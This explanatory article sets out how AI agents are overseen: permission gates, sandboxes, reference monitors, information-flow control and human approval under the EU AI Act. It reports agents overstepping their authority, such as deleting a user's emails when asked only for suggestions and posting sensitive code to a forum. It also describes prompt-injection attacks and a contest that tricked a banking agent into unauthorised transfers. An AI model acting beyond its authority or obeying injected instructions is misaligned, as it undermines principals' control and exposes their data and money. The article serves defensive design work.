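# Permission to act and trust in outputs in the oversight of AI agents

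## Whether an action may run and whether the work is right

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent takes a step, looks at the result and picks another, until it completes the task or needs something from a person. Overseeing an agent therefore involves two decisions. Before a step runs, a person or an automated system has to decide whether to allow it. When the agent hands over its work, a person has to decide whether the work is right. Overseers have limited time, and researchers and companies disagree about which decision should get more of it.

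Even in ordinary office work, an agent can judge correctly and still act without permission. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Emily, who asks her agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it also archives several threads and deletes a handful of emails. Emily checks the mailbox and finds that the archived threads were low-priority and the deleted emails were promotions, so she has lost nothing important. The agent judged the emails correctly, but it acted on them when she had asked only for suggestions.

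In an invented example of the opposite case, a sales manager asks an agent for last quarter's total sales. The agent works on a copy of the company's files, has no network connection, and can change nothing outside that copy. It adds up two spreadsheets without noticing that both include the northern region, and reports €4.2 million when the true total is €3.4 million. The manager relies on the wrong total to order stock, and the company ends up with goods it cannot sell. No limit on the agent's actions failed, and the manager had wanted it to open those files and add them up.

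### What an agent consists of

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes four components of an agent: the model, a harness, the tools, and the environment, meaning the product in which the agent runs and the files and systems it can reach. In its example, a user asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to submit receipts from a business trip. Claude transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, categorises the expense, and files it using the company's expense software, which is the tool in this case. If the software flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude might pause and ask whether to fetch the expense policy before trying again.

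Anthropic uses "harness" to mean the instructions and guardrails a model works under, such as a rule never to submit expenses without confirmation. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a United Nations University report, defines it more broadly as the runtime infrastructure between a model's output and external action. The broader sense is more useful for oversight. A model on its own only produces text. When an agent "sends an email", the model writes a request, and the harness, the software around the model, turns that request into a real message. The software can therefore block the request before it takes effect.

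A gate is a mechanism that decides, before an action runs, whether it may run, and a decision to let it run is a permission. An action is any step that reads or changes something outside the model. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls much the same thing as a gate an "execution boundary", defined as the last point at which a system can still deny a proposed action before it has an outside effect. Some gates are fixed rules, while others send the request to an action reviewer, who may be a person or a second model. Anthropic's products let users set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so a user can let Claude read a calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation.

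A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach. It sets these limits in advance, for whole classes of action. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the default sandbox lets the agent edit files and run routine commands in the current project folder and keeps the network off. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a practical reason for this is that the agent can take low-risk steps without asking the user to confirm each one.

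The output is the work the agent hands over, such as code, a report, a proof or a plain answer. An output check is a judgement of whether that work is correct and good enough for its use, and reliance means using the work as the basis for a belief, a decision or a further action. A small step can separate an output from an action. A draft email is an output, but sending it is an action. For this reason, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. A model that scores a loan application and an agent that rejects the applicant and files the refusal may use the same score, but the applicable law and the risks are different.

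### The four combinations

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The agent's authority is what the principal has permitted it to do, regardless of what it is technically able to do. Acting outside that authority is overreach, even if no harm follows. The terms come from the law of agency, which has long dealt with human agents such as brokers and employees. Zhang and colleagues borrow from it directly.

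They also turn the idea into something an evaluator can score. Each task in their benchmark has a contract with three parts: the principal's instruction, a set of completion criteria, and a set of actions that lie outside the assignment. Afterwards a judge reads the trajectory, the whole series of steps the agent took in one run. The run counts as complete if it meets at least one of the criteria. It counts as overreach if it contains at least one of the listed actions, however well the rest went. The judge settles the two points independently, so a run can land in any of four places. (Overreach turned up in 19.2 per cent of the runs.)

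Completion is a rougher notion than correctness, but the same grid works for both. Here it is for the inbox task.

| | The list of suggestions is correct | The list of suggestions is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Every action was within the agent's authority** | The agent reads the inbox, changes nothing and lists only messages Emily can spare. | The agent reads the inbox, changes nothing and lists a client's contract as junk. |
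| **At least one action was outside it** | The agent lists the right messages and has already deleted some of them. This is Emily's case. | The agent lists the contract as junk and has already deleted it. |

The sales figure belongs in the upper right cell. An overseer who checks only actions would pass everything in the top row, including the wrong list, while one who checks only the finished list would pass everything in the left column and miss the deletions.

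The grid does not include harm, which is easy to confuse with incorrectness. A wrong sales total does no damage if nobody reads it, and an agent can cause serious damage while producing correct work. In another of Zhang and colleagues' cases, a principal asks an agent to find out why a program will not compile and to consult a forum for help. The agent finds the right fix, but it also posts a reply on the forum from the principal's account that includes sensitive code. The fix was as good as Emily's list, but this time the agent's overreach exposed sensitive material. An agent can also cause a loss while staying within its authority and doing exactly what the principal asked, if the principal asked for the wrong thing.

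### What an agent can do, what a gate lets through and what the principal authorised

People use "allowed" for all three of these. The difference between the first two is clearest in Codex's settings. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates the sandbox mode, which determines what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask. Under the usual preset, the agent edits files in the project folder without asking but asks before editing files elsewhere or using the network.

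Neither setting records what the principal wants done in a particular task. Suppose a programmer opens Codex with this preset and types "tell me what is wrong with this function". The gate will let the agent rewrite the function, since the file is in the project folder, but the programmer asked for a diagnosis, and a rewrite may well be overreach. Conversely, a programmer who asks for the latest version number of a library has plainly authorised a web lookup, but a gate that keeps the network off will block it. Zhang and colleagues built their test environment around this gap. They deliberately left unauthorised actions technically possible, reasoning that an agent's ability to delete files in its workspace does not mean it has permission to delete them.

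In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of the field, Zhu and Cai (2026) write that a model can reason well without having authority to act, and that a weak model can be given broad credentials. They add that a high score for accurate tool use, measured against a reference answer, does not show that anyone authorised the action.

Conventional software largely writes authority into the gate, using roles and access lists that set sharp limits. Agents get most of their authority from instructions in ordinary language, and people disagree about what those cover. For *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer science students labeled 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. They chose whether the agent should act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. On the simple question of whether the agent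 should act at all, their agreement was 0.543 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If three people with similar training agree only that well, a gate cannot determine very reliably what an instruction permits either.

Pochampally usefully separates requests for facts, such as "Which of the two files called final_report.pdf do you mean?", from requests for authority, such as "May I permanently delete this file?" An agent may need to ask for authority even when it already knows every fact.

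### When an action is worth the risk

Suppose the principal has authorised a kind of action but the agent may get a particular instance wrong. A simple piece of decision theory tells the gate when to let it run. Let q be the probability that the action is bad. Let B be the benefit if it is good and L the loss if it is bad, both measured against doing nothing. Letting the action run has an expected gain of

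(1 − q)B − qL.

This is greater than zero when B is greater than q(B + L), so the gate should allow the action when

q < B / (B + L).

Suppose an agent proposes to run a clean-up script on a database, and a good script is worth B = 10 in whatever units the organisation prefers. On a disposable copy, a bad script wastes the few minutes it takes to make a new copy, say L = 5, so the threshold is 10/15, or about 0.67. On the live system, a bad script could destroy customer records, say L = 1,000, so the threshold drops to 10/1,010, or about 0.0099. If the same agent runs the same script in both places, with a 0.05 chance that the script is bad, the expected gain is 9.5 − 0.25 = 9.25 on the copy, where the script should run, and 9.5 − 50 = −40.5 on the live system, where it should not.

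The rule predates current AI agents. Horvitz derived it in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) for LookOut, a program that read incoming email and guessed whether the user wanted to schedule a meeting. He assigned a value to each of four outcomes (the user does or does not want the service, the program does or does not act) and found the probability at which acting and not acting are worth the same. Doctors have a version for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic form, due to Pauker and Kassirer, which says a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating a healthy patient. This is the same inequality, with H in place of L and the probability of disease in place of 1 − q.

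Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn that the formula assumes the probabilities and the values are independent of each other. If the same events go into both, the formula counts them twice. An overseer makes this mistake by setting L high because "this agent often breaks things", when q already includes how often it does.

Horvitz added a third option, asking the user. Suppose a question uses attention worth c = 1 to the user, who always answers correctly. Asking then has an expected gain of (1 − q)B − c, since the user stops the bad actions and lets the good ones through. Asking beats acting when qL is greater than c. On the disposable copy that means q above 0.2, so at q = 0.05 the agent should act without asking. On the live system it means q above 0.001, and at q = 0.05 asking has an expected gain of 8.5, against −40.5 for acting and zero for doing nothing. These results depend heavily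 on the assumption that the user reads the question and answers it correctly.

The rule's inputs can't be trusted very far. Darapaneni and colleagues list the harm per unreviewed action, for agents in production, among the quantities that no one has measured. But the rule often needs only rough estimates. With B = 10 and q = 0.05, the decision changes at L = 190. A team may not know whether L for losing its customer records is 800 or 3,000, but it can still be sure that L is above 190. Horvitz also let LookOut's users set the thresholds directly, and noted that a threshold chosen this way implies a view of the costs and benefits, even if nobody has stated it. An "always allow" setting also implies such a view.

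The rule does not handle authority well. In Emily's case, a promotional email was very unlikely to be valuable and the loss would have been tiny, so the rule would have allowed the deletion. It could be fixed by counting overreach as a loss in its own right, since it reduces Emily's trust and control, or by making authority a condition that an action must meet before its benefits are weighed. Pochampally's results bear on this choice. In 12 pairs of scenarios, the proposed action stayed the same and only the instruction changed, for example from "Move Project Sync to 3 PM" to a request to review the calendar for conflicts and report back. When the instruction no longer asked for the action, ten AI models' willingness to take it fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. The human labellers' votes to act fell much less, from 80.6 to 52.8 per cent. The models therefore treated the instruction as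 nearly a strict requirement, while the people treated it as a matter of judgement. However, the labellers were three students, a small sample of principals, and the models were judging a described action. They stopped to ask less often when they carried out the tasks themselves. Still, it would be rash to assume that every user wants the strict reading, since some, perhaps including Emily, might forgive the deleted promotions.

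### Why it matters whether an action can be undone

L is the quantity in the rule that engineers can most easily change, usually by making actions reversible. In Pochampally's example, a user tells an agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is a reasonable way to do that. The same instruction does not as clearly justify permanently deleting the thumbnail. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks reversibility as the most important criterion for deciding how far to automate an action, because it "converts an error into a cost".

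Companies already consider whether an action can be undone when deciding what to permit. When Codex starts, it checks whether the project folder is under version control, meaning that a program keeps earlier versions of the files. OpenAI recommends giving the agent write access to folders under version control and read-only access to others. Liu likewise advises institutions to ensure that any action that changes something can be interrupted, resumed and reversed.

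Being able to undo an action only helps if somebody notices the mistake in time. Suppose the loss is 5 if staff restore the live database from a backup and 1,000 if an error goes unrepaired, and that staff spot nine errors in ten before the backup expires. The average loss is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 104.5, and the threshold rises from 0.0099 to about 0.087, so a script with a 0.05 chance of being bad may now run. If staff spot only half of the errors, the average loss is 502.5 and the threshold is about 0.02, so the script has to wait even though the backup is just as good. Some actions can't be undone. Nobody can unsend a message that its recipient has read, and an agent that opens a private file has seen its contents, even though it changed nothing on the disk.

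In Pochampally's matched pairs, making an action irreversible cut AI models' willingness to act by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points, depending on the model. The size of the effect is uncertain because 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else.

### Relying on the output

The same arithmetic applies when the manager decides whether to use the sales figure, but the potential losses differ. She would lose perhaps 5 by letting the agent add up spreadsheets in a sandbox, since the worst it can do is spoil a copy. She might lose 1,000 by ordering stock on a wrong total. If a correct figure is worth 10 to her and the agent gets such sums wrong one time in twenty, she should let it run but not yet rely on its total. Tightening the sandbox would not help, because a sandbox limits which files and networks the agent can reach, and the damage from a wrong total comes through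 the manager's own purchase order.

An output check would help. Suppose a colleague recomputes the total by a method that catches nine wrong figures in ten and never rejects a right one. Out of every 1,000 figures, 950 are right and 50 are wrong, and the check lets 5 of the wrong ones through. A figure that passes therefore has a 5 in 955 chance of being wrong, or about 0.005. That is below the threshold of 0.0099, so she can place the order. She could also reduce the potential loss by ordering a small batch first or by buying from a supplier who takes returns. OpenAI likewise separates permission to act from trust in outputs. It advises Codex users, whatever their sandbox and approval settings, to treat the agent's code like any other proposed change, run targeted tests and review the differences line by line.

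Permission and correctness are harder to separate when nobody checks the output before it is used. If the manager also lets the agent place the order, the wrong total reaches the gate as a quantity in a purchase request. The gate can confirm that she authorised orders from this supplier, up to this amount, this week, but those checks can't reveal that the northern region was counted twice. Wu and colleagues state explicitly that their specification covers the conditions for releasing an action and does not establish that the evidence behind it is true or that the outcome will be correct.

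## The view that safety should rest on limits to what can run

Emily's agent deleted emails because it could. If her mail program had only let it read messages, her request for suggestions would have produced a list, however the agent understood it. Some computer scientists and security engineers would set up every agent this way. People would decide in advance what the agent may do, and ordinary software outside the model would enforce those limits, so safety would not depend on how well the model works. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) treat the model as an untrusted component that may propose anything, and let a small set of conventional programs decide what runs.

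### Why supporters do not want to rely on the model

Proponents of this view mainly argue that a model can't reliably tell its principal's instructions from other text it reads. An agent working through an inbox receives both its instructions and the emails as one stream of text. If an email contains a sentence worded like an instruction, the agent may obey it, a failure that security researchers call prompt injection. Training models to ignore such sentences helps, but the model has only the text to go on, and an outsider writing an email can copy any cue that marks a genuine instruction.

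Bhattarai and Vu state this as a theorem. If a system separates commands from data purely by a learned judgement of content, there is some content that it has a nonzero probability of treating as a command. They only sketch a proof, and the probability could be very small. They also point out that older software had the same problem and that engineers solved it with structure. A well-built database receives commands and values through separate channels, so it doesn't need to tell them apart by their content.

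A small chance of success can become a large one when attempts are easy to repeat. If each attempt has an independent 0.05 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 14 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.51, and for 50 attempts it is about 0.92. A rule against emailing outside addresses produces the same result on the fiftieth attempt as on the first.

Limits are also useful when nobody is attacking. The rule for when an action is worth its risk requires an estimate of q, the probability that the action is bad. For a new model on an unfamiliar task, that estimate may be little better than a guess. A limit instead caps L, the loss. If an agent can spend at most €500 a day, the company can lose at most €500 a day to its bad purchases, whether q is 0.01 or 0.9, and the company knows this before it has seen any of the agent's work. Researchers in AI control extend this approach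 by designing safeguards meant to hold even if the model works against its operators.

### The reference monitor

The basic design dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and run their own programs on it. Controlling who could use the computer would not have been enough, because a legitimate user might try to read secret files. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The list can be a table with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and entries such as "read" or "write" in the cells. In Emily's case, the cell for her agent and her inbox would contain only "read".

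Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- No program can tamper with it.
- It runs on every attempt, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A commercial operating system of the time failed all three requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check whenever the system's supervisor program ran on the user's behalf. Even if the supervisor itself counted as the monitor, it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test fully. Testers had also broken into the system in several exercises, and Anderson took this as sufficient evidence that it could not protect itself from tampering.

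The demand for complete testing came from experience. Teams of specialists had been trying to break into military and commercial systems, and every attempt that Anderson knew of had succeeded. He added that even a failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown. Likewise, an AI model's safety remains unknown even after it has passed a long series of safety tests. Nobody can examine a large model's response to every possible input, so a model cannot meet the third requirement. Bhattarai and Vu therefore keep language models out of the monitor entirely, which also rules out using a second model to judge the first.

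A reference monitor also has limits. Anderson's design assumes that the system has correctly identified its users, that the hardware works, and that the building and communication lines are secure.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight design principles that engineers still cite. The principle of least privilege holds that every program and every user should have only the privileges that the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended it mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors, so it suits an agent that makes mistakes as well as one under attack. Another principle, complete mediation, generalizes the reference monitor's second requirement and means that the system checks authority for every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of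 systems that save time by reusing the results of earlier checks. A gate that reuses an approval from the morning may let an action run in the afternoon, after the principal has withdrawn permission.

They also advised designers to start from no access and list what is allowed, because mistakes in a list of permitted items are easier to notice than mistakes in a list of forbidden ones. If an office forgets to put the calendar on its agent's list of permitted files, it will soon find out, because the agent cannot book a meeting. If the office instead lists forbidden files and leaves out the payroll folder, the agent can open that folder while everything seems to work.

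Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a conventional program, because an agent chooses its own way of doing the job. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of an assistant that has to prepare a report from a set of approved records. One plan processes the records on the company's own machine. Another collects a broader set of data and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it asks for, so an administrator who looks only at that plan will find nothing to cut. The saving comes from choosing the first plan. Zhou and Zhang write the choice as a search for a plan π such that

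π ∈ Π_q(g) and A(π) ⊆ G.

Here Π_q(g) is the set of plans that achieve goal g to at least quality q, A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π needs, and G is the set of permissions the principal has granted. If no plan qualifies, the agent can ask for a specific extra permission or offer a more modest result.

Without the quality term, the agent could satisfy the condition by doing nothing, since an empty plan needs no permissions. People can enforce a limit without judging the agent's work, but to choose a sensible one they need some idea of what adequate work would require.

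### A deterministic gate, step by step

A deterministic gate always gives the same answer to the same request in the same circumstances. In Bhattarai and Vu's version, the designer first writes a finite list of action types. For a research assistant, the list might include retrieving a document, summarising it, saving a note to memory, sending an email and declassifying text. Each type has fixed fields, like a paper form. The gate then works in three steps.

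1. **Propose.** The model picks an action type and fills in its fields, such as an email's recipient, subject and body.
2. **Decide.** A conventional program applies the rules to the proposal and its context, including whom the agent is acting for and where the content came from. One rule might deny any email containing confidential text unless a declassification step has come first.
3. **Execute.** If the answer is "allow", a trusted part of the harness sends the email.

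Their theorem says that if the rules program is deterministic, contains no language model and sees every action, then nothing the model writes can cause an action that is missing from the list or that the rules deny. The proof is simple because the only software able to send the email runs only after an "allow". The difficulty is in meeting the conditions. Bhattarai and Vu also state that they guarantee authorization, not the model's behaviour. The model can still suggest bad actions, and an agent with permission to send emails can send harmful ones.

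*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a gate of this kind that already works with several agent products. Each agent has a signed "passport" listing what it may do and within what limits, and the gate denies any action if either a valid passport or a matching policy is missing. The median decision takes 53 milliseconds, which is short compared with most of the actions the gate checks.

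Uchibeke, whose company develops the system, also ran a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. Attempts succeeded 74.6 per cent of the time under the most permissive policy, while none of 879 succeeded under the strictest. The strictest policy's result is less informative, because Uchibeke describes that policy as granting no capabilities and a spending limit of $0, which would block honest customers too. The permissive policy's result shows that a gate can work correctly and still give little protection if its policy is too loose. The gate approved 581 of the 586 requests that reached it, because the policy allowed them.

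The software that enforces a good policy can also allow more than the policy does. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user lets an agent send one particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues the agent a credential that specifies only "may send mail". The mail service would accept this credential even if the agent sent the summary to Bob. To prevent this, the installed controls must allow only actions that the approved policy permits. Engineers can sometimes check this mechanically if the policy uses simple rules and they have accurate descriptions of what each tool does. An update can make a description wrong without changing the tool's name, for example if the tool starts forwarding data to an outside service.

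Limits on totals can also be difficult to enforce. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item, which passes the job to two other agents, each with the same permission. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. To prevent this, the gate has to keep a shared count and reserve the single purchase before either agent goes ahead. Uchibeke's first version judges every request separately, so it could approve a series of small transfers that together exceed what the principal intended. A €500 daily limit caps the loss only if some part of the system adds up the day's spending.

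### The sandbox as a boundary

A sandbox restricts the environment in which an agent's programs run, rather than judging each request. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the settings the company uses for its own staff. Administrators require Codex to run with either read-only access or write access to its workspace, and users cannot override this requirement. The network settings let Codex reach expected sites, block certain others and require approval for unfamiliar ones. A second model handles some requests to go beyond these limits.

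The sandbox can enforce its limits without determining what the agent is trying to do. Even a program that Codex has just written can't reach a site the sandbox blocks. A gate that checks requests one at a time is weaker here, because once it has approved running a program, it may not detect what the program does next.

The sandbox is weaker where the meaning of an action matters. Uchibeke gives the example of an agent that is allowed to charge up to $100 per transaction but tries to charge $500. The sandbox lets the request through because the payment service is on the list of permitted sites. A gate that checks the amount would deny it. This is a good reason to use both, as Uchibeke recommends for any agent that handles money, data or code.

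### What watching and stopping can enforce

Even a perfect gate can enforce only certain kinds of rule. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a policy. Reference monitors and firewalls work this way. A gate that denies an action may let the program try something else instead of ending the run, but this makes little difference to which policies it can enforce. Schneider showed that such mechanisms can exactly enforce only policies that meet three conditions.

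1. The policy judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs that might have happened.
2. Once the beginning of a run has broken the policy, nothing that follows can repair it. In symbols, if P(τ) is false for some finite beginning τ, then P(τσ) is false for every continuation σ.
3. Every run that breaks the policy has already broken it after some finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a policy that meets all three a safety property. The term is narrower than the everyday word "safety" and roughly means "nothing bad happens".

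The rule "Never write outside this folder" qualifies because a mechanism can judge it from one run, a single outside write breaks it permanently, and that write happens at a definite step. A qualifying rule can also depend on what happened earlier. In Schneider's first example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The mechanism only has to record whether the program has read a file.

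The policy "the task gets finished" fails the second condition. The task is unfinished after the agent's first step, so the run breaks the policy at that point, but a later step may satisfy it. A mechanism that strictly enforced the policy would have to stop every agent at its first step. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. Even if a mechanism blocks every action except delivering the service, the seller can stop without delivering it.

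Adding a deadline does not help much. "The task gets finished within an hour" counts as a safety property because it names a definite bad event, the hour running out. But the mechanism can't enforce this property, because it can stop the agent but not the clock. So although every policy that these mechanisms enforce is a safety property, as Schneider showed, they can't enforce every safety property. Later researchers studied monitors that can also insert steps, and these can enforce more policies. To guarantee a finished task, though, such a monitor would have to be able to do the task itself.

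Limits on what can run are even less able to ensure that a report is true. Suppose two companies have identical sales files, and their agents take the same steps and report the same total, €3.4 million. One company's files are accurate, but at the other a clerk forgot to enter a large order. Any mechanism that checks only the agents' steps must accept both reports or reject both, although only one is true.

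The total that counted the northern region twice is a slightly different case, because the files contained evidence of the mistake. A gate could enforce the rule that no report leaves the system if its total disagrees with a second calculation, and that rule is a proper safety property. But somebody still has to write the second calculation and have reason to trust it, and the gate would not make that calculation more accurate.

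### Tracking where data came from and where it may go

Secrecy fails Schneider's first condition because whether a message gives away a secret depends on what the agent would have sent if the secret had been different, and one run can't show that. Mechanisms that protect secrets by watching a run and stopping it therefore enforce a stricter rule than people want. For example, a rule against sending any message after opening the salary file keeps salaries private, but it also blocks a message saying that Emily is running late.

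Information-flow control, a less crude approach, attaches labels to data, carries them along as programs copy and combine the data, and checks them before anything leaves. Its best-known use with agents is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) explain in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL divides the work between two models. One plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted material directly. The other reads that material, but it has no tools and can only return values. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes this as separating the agent's control flow (which steps it takes) from its data flow.

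Suppose Emily asks an agent built this way to send a summary to the partner named in her meeting notes.

1. The planning model sees her request and writes a short program, which fetches the notes, extracts the partner's address and sends the summary there.
2. The reading model goes through the notes and returns an address. If the notes also contain a sentence telling the agent to forward her whole mailbox, the reading model has no means of doing so, and the planning model never sees the sentence.
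3. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, records that the address came from the notes and the summary from Emily's files.
4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks whether the policy lets data from those sources go to that address. It might refuse an address taken from a document that outsiders can edit.

Zhou and Zhang explain the underlying idea by separating evidence from authority. If the user has already approved Alice, the agent can use a trusted directory to find her address. But following an instruction in a document to copy in Bob would require a new permission, which documents have no authority to grant.

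This protection can make agents less successful at the tasks users set. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves its success on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents with and without planted instructions. Bhattarai and Vu propose a target of less than a 10 per cent drop in task success for their own design, but they do not measure it.

The drop in performance may come from CaMeL's particular design. Garby and colleagues built an agent on a different foundation, with its checks always on. It performed about as well on the banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off, and it resisted the planted instructions in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. This is encouraging, although banking is only one setting. In both failures, the agent's own plan had marked outside data as trustworthy. The system deliberately allows this override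 because real policies need exceptions.

Tracking is also hard to get right. Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking that could let secret information escape. They wrote a computer-checked proof that their own system has a property called noninterference, which roughly means that changing a secret does not change the probabilities of what an outsider can observe. The guarantee still depends on people labelling sources correctly and putting a check on every sensitive tool.

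Fides, a similar system, labels each value for confidentiality and for integrity, meaning how trusted its source is. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested how well Fides detects flows of data from a source to a later action, using 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. The paper reports a score of 0.522 for Fides and 0.928 for its own tool, NeuroTaint, on a measure that combines missed flows and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The comparison favours NeuroTaint, because the same researchers built the benchmark around the kinds of flow that motivated its design. NeuroTaint also works only after a run has ended, so it can show an overseer what happened but can't stop it. Even so, 0.522 is a poor score for a system whose protection depends on following data correctly.

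Even perfect tracking would not prevent false outputs. Suppose Emily asks for a summary of a supplier's annual report, and the reading model misreads a table and reports a loss as a profit. The interpreter correctly records that the summary came from the supplier's report, and the policy correctly lets Emily see it, but the summary is still wrong. A high integrity label would not help either, because it describes the source, and even a company's most trusted files can contain a wrong figure.

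Bhattarai and Vu claim that labels and logs have some benefit for the reliability of outputs, because they allow people to identify the sources behind any claim, reconstruct the steps that led to it and rule out unauthorized influence. This would help the sales manager, who could see that two spreadsheets went into the total, but she would have to open them to check whether they overlapped. Bhattarai and Vu also describe how a tentative remark in one document can become a plain statement in a summary and then an assumption in somebody's analysis. With a good log, a reader could trace the assumption back to the original remark, but would probably do so only if they already had some reason to doubt the conclusion.

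## The view that a person or a second model should approve risky actions

Fixed limits work best when somebody can foresee what an agent will need to do. A company may want its agent to delete old customer records in March but not in April, when the auditors arrive, and whoever wrote the rules in January probably didn't allow for that. Many developers keep fixed limits for routine work and send anything beyond them to an action reviewer, who decides case by case. Until recently, the reviewer was usually the agent's user. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both made a second model the reviewer in their coding agents, so that the agents could work longer without stopping.

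### Why the reviewer should be a person

Supporters of human approval start from the fact that only a principal can extend an agent's authority. If Emily's agent had asked before deleting the promotional emails and she had said yes, the deletion would have been within its authority.

This is a reason to ask the principal, or someone the principal has delegated the decision to. A colleague with no say over Emily's mailbox, for example, can't authorise the deletion any more than a model can.

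They also argue that someone must answer for the result. If an agent destroys a customer's records, the customer will want to know who allowed it. A company can discipline an employee who approved the deletion without reading the request, but it can't do anything comparable to a model. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article for privacy professionals, explains that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely its overseer followed the instructions. The overseer also needs enough training and authority to question what the system does, because it makes little sense to hold people responsible for approvals they could not understand or were not free to refuse.

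### What European law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include some used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of this requirement. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

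These duties cover both actions and outputs, but they do not generally require a person to approve each action in advance. Paragraph 5 comes closer to requiring this for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed to a list of names. The organisation using the system may not act or decide based on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies the extra check by the serious consequences of a wrong match and allows the system's operator to be one of the two people.

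Paragraph 5 therefore makes an output check a condition of acting, but with a large exception. The requirement for two people does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In those settings, a person can lose their liberty because of a wrong match.

None of these duties applies yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU published an amending regulation on 24 July 2026. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, lists a delay to the high-risk rules among the regulation's main changes. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in Annex I, which covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

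Regulators still have to decide how to test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works. Only an experiment can show whether people press a stop button in time, since a checklist just confirms that the system has one.

### What an approval should fix

People often approve something vaguer than the action that follows. A teacher who tells an agent to "publish the grades" has not specified which version to publish or who should receive it. The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* sets out a stricter procedure, in which an approval covers one exact effect in one exact state and never a goal. In its example, an agent publishes a make-up quiz for one student.

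1. The agent prepares a record of the action without carrying it out. The record names the course, the quiz, the student and the opening and closing times. It includes a digest of the questions, which is a short code that changes if anyone edits them. It also lists conditions, such as that the student has made no attempts and the quiz is still unpublished.
2. A person reads the record and approves it. The system stores the person's identity, a digest of the whole record, an expiry time 15 minutes later and a number that works only once.
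3. Just before the action runs, software computes the digest again and checks that every condition still holds. If anything has changed, it stops, and the agent has to prepare a new request.
4. Afterwards the system saves a receipt that shows who approved the action and what effects followed. It checks those effects directly, because the agent's own report is not evidence.

The lecture ends with an exercise in which one score changes after a teacher has approved publishing 120 students' grades. Under this procedure the digest no longer matches, so the teacher has to approve again, even if the new score is correct. This is inconvenient, but without the second check the system could publish grades that differ from the ones the teacher approved.

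Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval protects an action only if it meets two conditions. Someone who has taken control of the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must be tied to the exact action that runs. Typing "yes" in the agent's own chat window fails the first condition, because the agent controls that window. A one-time code that could release any action fails the second. European payment rules already require this second condition for online purchases. The code a customer enters must be linked to the amount and the payee on the screen, and changing either one cancels the code.

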